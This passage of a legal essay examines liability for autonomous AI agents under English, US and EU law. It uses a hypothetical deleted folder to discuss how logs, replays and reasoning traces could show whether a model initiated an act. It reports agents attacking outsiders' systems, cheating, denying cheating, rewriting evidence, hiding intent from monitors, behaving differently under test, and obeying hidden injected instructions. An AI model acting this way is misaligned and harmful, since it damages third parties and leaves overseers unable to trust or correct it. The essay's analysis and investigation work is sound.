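Under the taskforce's approach, liability for the same act can depend on who initiated it. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026), the senior English judge who chairs the taskforce, mentions a report of an Australian AI agent that improperly moved its user up the queue for gym classes. If a user had told such an agent to cheat, the developer could compare itself to the knife manufacturer. If the user had innocently asked for a place and the agent had cheated to get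 it, the developer or deployer would, on the English view, probably be liable to anyone who suffered a recoverable loss. If a website had planted hidden instructions in its booking page, the developer could again blame a bad actor, though the claimant would ask why the agent obeyed a web page.

Developers therefore have reason to give different accounts in different courts. In a criminal trial, it helps a company if the model acted on its own, because then no employee intended the crime. In an English negligence claim, the company would rather show that an outsider caused the act. The distinction also matters to the victim, because proving only that the agent did the damage does not show which of the taskforce's two positions applies.

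The phrase "highly likely" is also stronger than the rest of the statement supports. A developer can be liable in negligence only if it owed the victim a duty of care. The taskforce thinks the developer of a narrow application, such as a tool for reading medical scans, may owe one if it should have known that doctors would miss the tool's errors. It thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A&O Shearman describe the companies in between as a "squeezed middle". These companies may be liable to their customers but have no contract that lets them recover the money from the model's developer. The taskforce acknowledges that when AI is more autonomous, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable without developing the law.

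A claimant could argue instead that a developer created a "source of danger" by releasing a capable model without suitable safeguards. The taskforce considers this "not impossible" but likely to be rare. A&O Shearman think the comparison with knives may be weaker than the taskforce suggests, because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread harm. They also cite *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty to workers in Bangladesh after selling a ship that was likely to go to a dangerous breaking yard there. But English judges remain reluctant to recognise a duty to an unlimited group of people.

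Several parties may also have contributed to one loss. English law sometimes allows a claimant to show that a careless party "materially contributed to the damage", even if that party's contribution was neither necessary nor sufficient. Mishcon de Reya report that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the gap in proving causation is more theoretical than real, because courts have coped with hard cases before, such as claims over mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Those claims offer only limited reassurance, because they did not raise the question of whether the thing that caused the harm was following someone's instructions.

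### Suing over the product

Some claims do not require proof of carelessness. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) lists three kinds of American liability that could apply to AI. Sellers are strictly liable for injuries from defective products, and people who carry out abnormally dangerous activities are strictly liable for the foreseeable harm they cause. Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs, and courts could plausibly extend that rule to AI agents, although the English taskforce would not extend it.

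Product liability claims have made the most progress in court. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Megan Garcia sued over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate people, including figures from television. The defendants argued that the app was not a product and that constitutional free speech protection defeated every claim. Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true because the defendants had moved to dismiss the case before trial.

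Conway let most of the suit continue. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her finding that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from those defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* explains that the case also raised the question of whether a developer such as Google could be liable for supplying a component.

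This approach largely avoids the question of initiative. No employee wrote the chatbot's messages, and nobody can easily say whether the company, the boy or the model steered the conversation. Garcia could argue that the app should have kept children out without settling that question. On this view, a company that sells a machine with unpredictable output has chosen to sell a product that needs safeguards.

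It is a weak precedent, however, because Conway decided only that Garcia could proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the app was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned at the time that such early victories might give plaintiffs "false hope". American product liability law also mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so a claimant who has lost only money, or perhaps only files, usually has to bring a different kind of claim.

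The European Union has changed its legislation instead of waiting for its courts. According to Vos, the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the Union now relies on its Product Liability Directive of October 2024. That directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

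Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. This comes close to abolishing the autonomy defence, and unlike the California statute, it does so under strict liability.

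A manufacturer can use unforeseeability as a defence only by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Showing that the company itself never expected the act is not enough. Researchers have published many tests in which agents broke rules to reach their goals, so this defence already looks difficult for that kind of misbehaviour.

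It may be harder to decide whether an online agent is a product at all. Vos describes three routes to product liability identified by the European Law Institute, a legal research body: the offering may itself be software, a service that runs on defective software in the background, or a service that forms a component of a product such as an app. Vos expects these complexities to cause difficulty and confusion, which he calls "the very antithesis of legal certainty".

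### Acting together and drifting apart

Yao's paper proposes choosing between these rules by looking at how an agent's conduct fits its user's plan. It draws on Michael Bratman, a philosopher who explains acting together in terms of plans that depend on one another. Yao claims only that agents imitate this pattern well enough for the comparison to be useful, not that they really share plans with people.

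In *pure tool use*, a person controls every step, and ordinary product law applies. In *collaborative planning*, the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the person acts on the AI's advice. Two American lawyers did the latter when they filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In *autonomous drift*, the agent changes its goal or direction without checking with the user.

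Yao gives an example from the New York Times in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He had set the goal but had never considered buying his way in. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, who decides how to do the job. A client is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. Responsibility may then fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent agree to large payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

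Yao applies an old rule about employees to drift. An employer is liable if a delivery driver causes an accident on a small detour, but not if the driver has abandoned the deliveries for a day at the seaside, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao argues that when an agent goes on a frolic, the user is not liable and the developer is strictly liable, because it designed a system that could abandon the user's plan without having to check.

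The rule about frolics supports only the first half of that conclusion. When an employer escapes liability, the victim can still sue the driver, but nobody can sue the agent. The developer's liability has to come from product law, which requires a defect. If the mere ability to drift is a defect, every agent that drifts is defective, and the analogy with employees adds nothing to the argument.

Under Yao's boundary, even a prohibited act counts as collaboration if the agent's log connects it to the user's goal by ordinary means-end reasoning. An act counts as drift only if the agent has substituted a different goal. Deleting the café owner's folder to make room for tidier ones would therefore be collaborative planning, and so would most of the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents were trying to pass their test. This boundary separates using forbidden means from pursuing a goal nobody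 gave, but "collaboration" is an odd word for disobedience, and an agent can log a connection between almost any act and its task.

The proposal is more persuasive about what a careful developer should do. Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent must get confirmation before any high-risk act, show how certain it is and where its information comes from, and check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The developer or deployer must also keep reliable logs. Judges can look for these specific measures when they consider breach. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. A judge could see that the agent was able to publish accusations about a named person without anyone reading them first, even without knowing why it wrote them.

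Yao admits that nobody has tested the framework against real judgments and that users may approve every request out of habit. A confirmation step also works only if the surrounding software enforces it, because an agent that ignores one instruction may ignore another.

### The deleted folder in three legal systems

In *California*, the café owner would first sue the bookkeeping firm for breach of contract and negligence. The firm cannot argue that the agent acted by itself. It can argue that the deletion was unforeseeable, but its own instruction not to delete suggests otherwise. Its better argument is that it took reasonable care by forbidding deletion and keeping a backup. The owner would answer that the firm left the agent with the access to delete both copies, and could have removed that access in a few minutes.

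The claim against the developer is harder. American negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss between strangers, and in a 2003 insurance case a California appeals court held that losing stored data was not a physical loss. A court that took the same view here might dismiss the claim without considering the new statute. If the claim went ahead, the developer could blame the firm for granting the permission, and perhaps the owner for keeping no other copy.

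In *England*, the contract would again matter most, because the law implies a promise to provide the bookkeeping service with reasonable care and skill. The taskforce thinks that a professional who fails to oversee an AI's output is likely to be negligent, and an unsupervised overnight run with permission to delete is a plain example. If the owner sued the developer, they could quote the taskforce's view that liability for autonomous acts is "highly likely". But the Court of Appeal held in 2014 that a database is not something a person can physically possess, so an English judge might also see the lost records as a financial loss, for which strangers rarely owe a duty. Strict liability would not help the owner, because it does not apply to pure software. If the owner was partly at fault, the court could reduce the damages but not refuse them.

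Suppose that a supplier's invoice contained hidden instructions for AI agents to delete the folder. The developer's position in England improves, because a malicious third party caused the loss, unless the developer should have prevented agents from following such instructions. This helps the firm less, because it promised to take care of the records, and a careful firm would have protected them from outsiders as well as from its own software.

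Under the *European Union's* directive, the owner could sue the developer without proving carelessness, assuming the developer released the agent after the new rules took effect. People are entitled to expect that an agent sold for office work will not destroy files it has been told to keep. The hidden text in the invoice would matter much less than in England, because a manufacturer's liability does not shrink when an outsider's act combines with a defect in the product to cause the damage. The owner would still have to show that the agent was defective, though the directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions would give some help. The owner would not have to show whether the idea of deleting the folder came from the model or the supplier.

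However, the directive covers the destruction of data only if the data are not used for professional purposes. The café owner could claim from the developer the cost of recovering the family photographs, but would get nothing under the directive for the ten years of invoices. The owner would have to sue the bookkeeping firm for those under national law, where the firm's carelessness may matter again.

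## What evidence could show that the model initiated the act

In England, the café owner's claim against the developer could depend on whether the agent deleted the folder unprompted or followed text that a supplier hid in an invoice. The owner's loss would be the same in both cases. To show that the model initiated the deletion, someone has to rule out five other explanations: an instruction from the user, an instruction from the developer or deployer, an instruction hidden in something the agent read, an ambiguous task, and a malfunction.

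Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of record. The *instruction record* stores all the text that directed the model, including the developer's and deployer's standing instructions, the user's requests and the material the agent read as it worked. The *action log* is a time-stamped list of what the agent did with its tools. An investigator would also want to know what permissions the agent had, which version of the model was running, and what it wrote in its reasoning trace.

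### Ruling out the other explanations

Whether a user ordered the act is the easiest thing to check, provided the record is complete. The investigator searches everything the bookkeeper typed for anything that amounts to an order to delete, such as a request to free up space by any means. Some agents also keep notes between sessions, so a remark from March may still influence what the agent does in June. If the firm stored only that night's conversation, finding no order in it is weak evidence that the bookkeeper never gave one.

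Users seldom see the developer's and deployer's instructions. An investigator needs the text that reached the model in that run, which may differ from what people meant to send. For instance, someone who read only the prompt AISI intended would have missed the misconfigured ones. The investigator also needs the model version, because a developer can change an agent's behavior by updating the model without changing any instructions.

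To check for hidden instructions, the investigator needs a copy of the text as the model received it, including any white lettering on a white background. A log entry showing that the agent opened an invoice is not enough. If the agent had listed the café's folder for deletion before it opened the invoice, the idea did not come from the invoice. A planted instruction may also come from another agent, as when one of AISI's agents left public directions for reusing its accounts. The investigator then has to examine the other agent's records to see whether a person directed it.

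Ambiguity is harder to resolve, because people can disagree about what even a perfect record means. For example, the Australian gym-booking agent hacked into the gym's system and removed somebody else's reservation, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier called this "genie-like behavior", because the user gets the wish in an unexpected way. A court would have to ask, as it does with contracts, what a reasonable person would have taken the request to include. The agent's permissions help answer that, because an agent that has to break into a system to carry out a request has very probably gone beyond it.

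To detect a malfunction, the investigator compares the command the model issued with what the software did. If the model issued a command to move the folder to an archive and the storage program erased it, the program failed. In some cases, a malfunction explains only part of what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model determined that the task was now impossible and tried to abort it, but the command did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured the software around the model. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into a third party's machine, collected more passwords and read somebody's personal information. The misconfiguration explains why the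 model was still running, but it does not explain the break-in.

An agent's permissions also show who gave it the opportunity to act. Defeating a control, as OpenAI's agents did, is stronger evidence of initiative than using access that somebody left open.

Even complete records may not show whether the model initiated the act. Suppose the invoice did contain hidden text, and the agent read it twenty minutes before deleting the folder. The agent may have obeyed the text, or it may have ignored the text and deleted the folder because the drive was full, and the log is consistent with both explanations.

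### Replaying the deletion

Investigators can test such accounts by replay, which means running the same model again from the recorded situation. They pick a moment before the act, ideally before the agent read the disputed text. They load the same version of the model, with the same settings, and give it everything it had received by that point. Simulated tools replace the real ones and return plausible results, so the test deletes no real files. The investigators let the agent continue and note whether it deletes the folder. They repeat this many times from the same moment because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the agent may delete the folder on one run and ask the user a question on the next. Then they change one element of the situation, repeat the whole series and compare how often the agent deletes the folder.

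In a hypothetical case, the agent deletes the folder in 12 of 100 runs with the full record, and in 11 of 100 runs after the investigators remove the hidden text. The text seems to explain very little. If it never prevents a deletion that would otherwise have happened, it accounts for about one deletion in twelve. To show that the supplier's text probably caused this deletion, a developer would need the text to account for more than half of the deletions, as it would if removing it cut the count from 12 to 5.

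At a rate of 12 deletions in 100 runs, the firm could expect a deletion about every eight nights if it ran the agent nightly with the drive full. The developer therefore could not argue that the deletion must have come from something other than the model just because the model repeats it in so few runs.

A hundred runs of each kind are too few for a precise answer. By the usual statistical formula, the hidden text in this example might have raised the rate by as much as 10 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 8, so it could have doubled the risk without the investigators detecting it. With 10,000 runs of each kind and the same percentages, the margin of error would be less than one point either way. Rare conduct is even harder to study. If the agent deletes a folder once in 5,000 runs, a hundred replays will probably produce no deletions with or without the text, and the investigators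 will learn nothing about the cause.

More replays cannot make up for differences from the original conditions. The log may have omitted a warning that the original agent received about the full drive, or the developer may have retired that version of the model. The replays then show what a similar agent does in a similar situation. Comparing them can still be informative, but if the hidden text took effect only in combination with the missing warning, the replays would wrongly suggest that the supplier was not responsible.

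Where the replay starts can also distort the result. The agent may have copied the supplier's suggestion into its own notes before deleting the folder. If the investigators remove the text from the invoice but start the replay after the agent wrote those notes, the suggestion is still in the notes, and they may conclude that the invoice made no difference.

A replay can identify causes, but many causes are not instructions. If the investigators free some space on the drive in the replay, the deletions may stop, but a full drive is not an instruction to delete files. Withdrawing the request to tidy the folders would probably stop them too, because the agent would have nothing to do. Someone still has to read whatever text made the difference and decide whether a person was asking for the deletions.

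### Replays of the real attacks

The best-documented replays concern Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a real software project during AISI's tests. The innocent explanation was that the model had mistaken the project's maintainer for a character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), a study by AISI's own researchers, tested that explanation. Because an agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, it periodically summarises its work during a long task. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and replaced misleading words, such as "persona", with neutral ones. They then inserted up to sixteen clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They ran each version 25 times in a simulator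 with no internet access.

The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all sixteen in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. The model had apparently processed the information, because after about four clarifications, when asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers then added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only three runs.

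These results weaken the argument that the attack was an honest mistake about who was real, since correcting the mistake did not change what the model did. They also suggest that an explicit prohibition could have made a large difference, which is relevant to whether AISI was careful enough. The three runs in which the model violated the prohibition are the study's clearest examples of conduct the model initiated, but the sample is so small that the true rate of violations could be from about 3% to 31%.

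The summary already contained the plan of attack, and the researchers counted further preparation as continuing it. The experiment therefore measured whether the model would stop and doesn't show why it had started. A defendant's expert would raise this limitation.

The other experiment started at an earlier point in the events, with 100 simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and the agent could reach outsiders who had nothing to do with the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Every model faced the same challenges, so the models themselves probably account for most of the difference. This is useful evidence of initiative, because it is hard to say that an instruction called for an attack if it leads one capable model to attack outsiders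 and another to leave them alone.

Anthropic replayed its own incidents and got less uniform results. In one experiment, it returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing malicious software on PyPI, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that possibility in its reasoning in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the signs. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told bluntly that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

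That statement worked much better than AISI's sixteen clarifications, possibly because Anthropic placed it in the latest result the model received, whereas AISI placed the clarifications in a summary of earlier work. Another Anthropic experiment supports this explanation. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. So if a prohibition inserted just before the act works perfectly in a replay, lawyers should be wary of the result, because the same prohibition might have done much less at the start of a ten-hour task.

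Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, changed its behaviour when told that access was forbidden. Showing it that the company was real made almost no difference, and it still accessed the company's site in about two-thirds of runs. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced that to 23%, and a firm note in the user's instructions reduced it to zero. This looks more like a case of an ambiguous task, in which the model apparently took the company to be part of the exercise. It could have checked, and Anthropic criticises it for not doing so, but its conduct depended on a gap in its instructions more than Mythos 5's did.

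The replays also show that a single log can be unrepresentative. Anthropic's unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The original run was unusually fortunate, and so weaker evidence of good judgement than it seemed. Likewise, a single harmful act, such as a deletion, does not show how likely the agent is to repeat it.

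Anthropic called its models' reasoning biased, meaning that they read evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It used "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task, which is different from the legal state of mind a prosecutor would have to prove in a person. It later examined the AISI incident separately in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic regarded the model's behaviour there as severe.

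AISI had set up the test and Anthropic had made the model, so each had an interest in blaming the other's work. Anthropic's findings are more credible because they go against its interest, and the two organisations broadly agree. But they shared findings as they worked, so their agreement is not entirely independent. METR has agreed to review Anthropic's four incidents and is also receiving AISI's records, but it has not yet published its findings on either.

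If a model has done the same thing in past runs under quite different instructions, no single instruction is likely to be the cause. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the four it knew about. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI scanned about 40,000 of its own transcripts. A small number of matches is hard to interpret because most of those agents may never have had the opportunity to attack anybody.

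### Reasoning traces as evidence of purpose

A model writes its reasoning trace as it works, before anyone has accused it of anything. Some traces are incriminating. In one, an OpenAI agent accepted that attacking Hugging Face was outside the intended scope and decided to continue because its peers were doing it. That is hard to read as a misunderstanding of the task.

Excuses in a trace deserve less trust than admissions, because whatever pushes a model to finish its task may also lead it to produce a reason why finishing is acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real and compiled fifteen types of bad argument from the answers. Mythos 5 most often argued that the maintainer must be a planted AI because the project contained a file of guidance for an AI coding tool, but many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that a fair exercise has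 to be solvable, so the person it needed to deceive must be part of the exercise, which assumes what it is supposed to prove. All the bad arguments the researchers saw supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They found similar errors in a preliminary look at the model's traces.

To measure this bias, Anthropic showed each tool result that Mythos 5 had received during the PyPI incident, without any context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so while it had a task to finish. Anthropic now regrets making strong claims in July about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

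Questioning the model afterwards is no more reliable. Opus 4.7 usually answered that it was authorised to access the real company's system, but when Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that nobody had. A lawyer could get either answer by choosing the question. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when it was promised that its operators would not read the reply. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked.

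The absence of a plan or intention from a trace is also weak evidence that the model had none. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in AISI's replays contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Training can also teach a model to keep a plan out of its trace and still act on it. In the OpenAI study *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), a model penalised for openly planning shortcuts in its reasoning learned to hide its intent while still taking them. An investigator who finds no sign of intent in a trace therefore needs to know whether the developer ever penalised the model for revealing it.

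Researchers can instead examine the model's internal activity, but the tools for this are still crude. Anthropic used one that translates this activity in Mythos 5 into ordinary sentences. On 234 occasions the model's written reasoning referred to the environment as simulated, and on 44 of those the tool's output indicated that it was real. This may mean that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic regards the result as weak because the tool's output is sometimes fabricated.

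A trace is more useful when investigators test the reasons in it. If Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer because it thought he was simulated, correcting that belief should have reduced the attacks, but it did not. Without such a test, a well-written excuse can be persuasive. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, an AI system that reads traces for signs of dangerous conduct, would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing real was at stake. A judge who had only the trace could make the same mistake.

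### Models that suspect a test

A replay is a test, and a model that detects this may behave differently. It may attack more freely if it treats its surroundings as fake, since nobody would get hurt, or behave better than usual if it detects signs that researchers are checking its ethics.

AISI's researchers ran into both problems. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs of the simulated challenges that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the July incident. Claude Opus 5.5 never carried on with the attack, but it often mentioned in its reasoning that this might be a test of alignment, so its restraint may not carry over to real work. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, although it correctly identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked.

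Newer models are likely to be harder to replay. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read its internal activity, and judged that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, an expert cannot correct the replay counts for this awareness.

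Comparing two sets of replays partly avoids the problem, because a model that is equally suspicious in both should be biased in much the same way. But the edits themselves can make the model suspicious. For example, a summary that insists in sixteen different ways that somebody is real does not read like ordinary working notes. The safest edits are small, such as removing a line of hidden text from an invoice.

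Models also sometimes suspect they are being tested when they are not. According to an OpenAI figure cited by Järviniemi and colleagues, one of the company's models showed such suspicion 0.76% of the time in internal use. So if the bookkeeping agent had written that the café's folder was probably fake, this would not show that the firm had given it reason to think so.

### Whether training counts as an instruction

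A defender of the tool premise can accept all of this evidence and still object that training is something people do. On this view, Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project because Anthropic had trained it in a certain way, and anyone who calls the act the model's own has stopped looking for the human cause too early. Järviniemi and colleagues offer some support for this. They suspect that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, regardless of the evidence, but they did not have the training data to check.

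Anthropic had the data and found no single cause. Biased reasoning occurred during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, but did not become more common as that stage went on. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced it. The developer evidently has some control over the tendency, even if it cannot identify the source.

The best reply to the objection is that causing a disposition differs from instructing an act. A company that pays its sales staff entirely by commission may cause some of them to lie to customers. It may deserve blame, and a regulator may fine it, but it has not told anyone to lie. An instruction identifies an act, or a kind of act, that somebody wants done. Nobody at Anthropic is known to have wanted its models to deceive this maintainer or software maintainers in general.

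An objector may answer that sales staff have minds of their own, whereas a model has only what its developer put into it. But developers do not write a model's tendencies into it one by one. They choose examples and rewards, then run tests to find out what they have produced, much as Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to do. The objection also implies that every effect of training is an instruction. If that were so, Anthropic would have instructed Mythos 5 to attack the maintainer and, through its safety training, not to, and nobody could say whether the model had obeyed.

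The difference between a disposition and an instruction narrows when a developer knows what it is rewarding. Suppose a company noticed that one of its training exercises rewarded a model for breaking into outsiders' systems, and kept the exercise because it found the skill useful. A court could fairly treat that as a general instruction to break in. OpenAI's training rewarded an agent for taking over a machine to change a time stamp, but apparently by accident, so that case is closer to the badly designed commission.

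Training records could show where a case belongs between these extremes, if they include the exercises the developer used, the behavior it rewarded and what the staff noticed at the time. Investigators could also replay the same night's work with copies of the model saved at different stages of its training. If deletions rose from 1 run in 100 to 12 in 100 (again, invented numbers) after a particular set of exercises, those exercises probably created the tendency. The investigators would have to read the developers' emails to find out whether anyone had wanted that result.

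## Who keeps the records and whether courts can use them

The developer may be the defendant, and it holds the emails, training records and saved copies of the model that could show what it wanted. Possible defendants also hold most other evidence of initiative. If the café owner sues over the deleted folder, the bookkeeping firm has its own instructions to the agent and perhaps an action log, the developer has the model, and the owner has none of these.

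Even AISI lacked some of the best evidence about its own incident. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic could read the full reasoning traces of its own models, while AISI was using other companies' models and received only summaries of their reasoning. AISI warns that these summaries may be less faithful than the originals. A bookkeeping firm that rents a model is unlikely to get more than AISI did.

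The agent may also have written or rewritten part of the record, as AISI's agent did when it edited its public posts to make them look harmless. Lowenstein Sandler suggests asking whether an agent needs permission to change any system that may later serve as evidence and, if it does, keeping a separate log that nobody can alter.

### What companies store and for how long

How long a record lasts usually depends on a company's settings and contracts. In 2025 OpenAI normally erased a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it. It normally waited 30 days before erasing the text that business customers' software exchanged with its models, though some customers had arranged for it to keep none. A deployer can store its own copy, but that copy may include only the agent's actions and not the emails and web pages the agent read, which an investigator would need to check for hidden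 instructions.

Anthropic discovered its incidents months after they happened, so a 30-day retention limit would have destroyed much of the evidence. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies choose one important task an agent performs and try to establish from the records alone what instructions and limits it had, whom it contacted, which acts needed approval and which model was running. The firm also suggests asking which of those records would still exist 90 days later.

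Losing the log hinders an investigation more than losing the model, because without the log nobody can reconstruct the situation from which to start a replay. If only the model is lost, investigators can still read what happened, but they can replay it only with a different version. A retired model may still exist, since retirement usually means that customers can no longer use it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had released, and of future models in significant internal use, for as long as the company exists. The promise is voluntary, and an exact replay requires more than the weights.

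### The European logging duty

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs' purposes include identifying situations in which the system may present a risk and monitoring it after its release, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP.

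These duties were due to begin for many systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The National Law Review explains that the first group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the second includes AI in medical devices and machinery.

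An agent that buys coffee or tidies folders is unlikely to be in either group, so its deployer would have no duty under article 12 even after those dates. The article also requires logs of "events", without specifying that a log must contain the full text the model received or its reasoning trace. A log could therefore satisfy the Act by showing that the agent opened an invoice and deleted a folder, without showing whether the invoice contained an instruction to delete it. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since Anthropic's January incident was already more than six months old when the company found it.

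### Making a defendant hand over its records

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives claimants much more help. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.

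The court can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form. The law firm CMS reads this as requiring manufacturers to prepare a summary for the person suing them, which independent experts have mostly done until now. This could matter a great deal for AI agents, because a company could otherwise comply by handing over a million lines of logs. But the defendant could use the summary to describe the agent's conduct favourably, so the claimant would still need the logs themselves.

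Other presumptions help the claimant when disclosure is not enough. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Courts may consider the use of machine learning when deciding whether proof is excessively difficult, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

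The Directive is weak where records no longer exist. A defendant must disclose what is "at the defendant's disposal", but the disclosure article contains no duty to create or keep a log. A developer that erased everything after 30 days could argue that it had nothing to disclose and so did not breach the duty. The claimant could answer that the missing log makes proof so difficult, but the Directive mentions technical and scientific complexity in particular, which a deleted file does not involve. Claimants have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, so logs will often be gone by the time anyone asks for them.

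The company in court may not be the one with the best records either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if another company built the model. A claimant can also sue the maker of a defective component, and would often need to do so to get the reasoning trace. None of this helps people whose losses are purely financial. ActuIA cites JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October that customers who give an agent their banking credentials would bear any losses themselves.

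English courts could respond more directly to a missing record. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a judge may draw inferences against a defendant, or treat the claimant's evidence more generously, if the defendant's failure to record or retain information contributed to the uncertainty. Because this covers failure to record as well as failure to retain, a company that never switched on its logging would be no better off than one that deleted its logs.

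American claimants have broad powers to obtain existing evidence but weaker protection when the evidence they need doesn't exist. In discovery, the exchange of evidence before a civil trial, a party can demand any relevant material that is proportionate to the case and within the other side's control. The federal rules also let a party test or sample electronic information, which could support a request to run replays. If the café owner sued only the bookkeeping firm, the owner would need a subpoena to get the developer's records.

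The duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a party should expect a lawsuit. A firm that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days does nothing wrong if nobody has complained by then. If it deletes them after the owner has phoned to complain, a US federal judge can order measures to cure the harm to the owner's case. But the judge can tell the jury to assume that the lost logs were unfavourable only after finding that the firm intended to deprive the owner of them. Careless deletion therefore carries much lighter penalties than deliberate deletion, and proving which it was requires evidence from the firm itself.

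### Reports to the authorities

A report to a regulator may put some facts on record before anyone sues. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for large developers.

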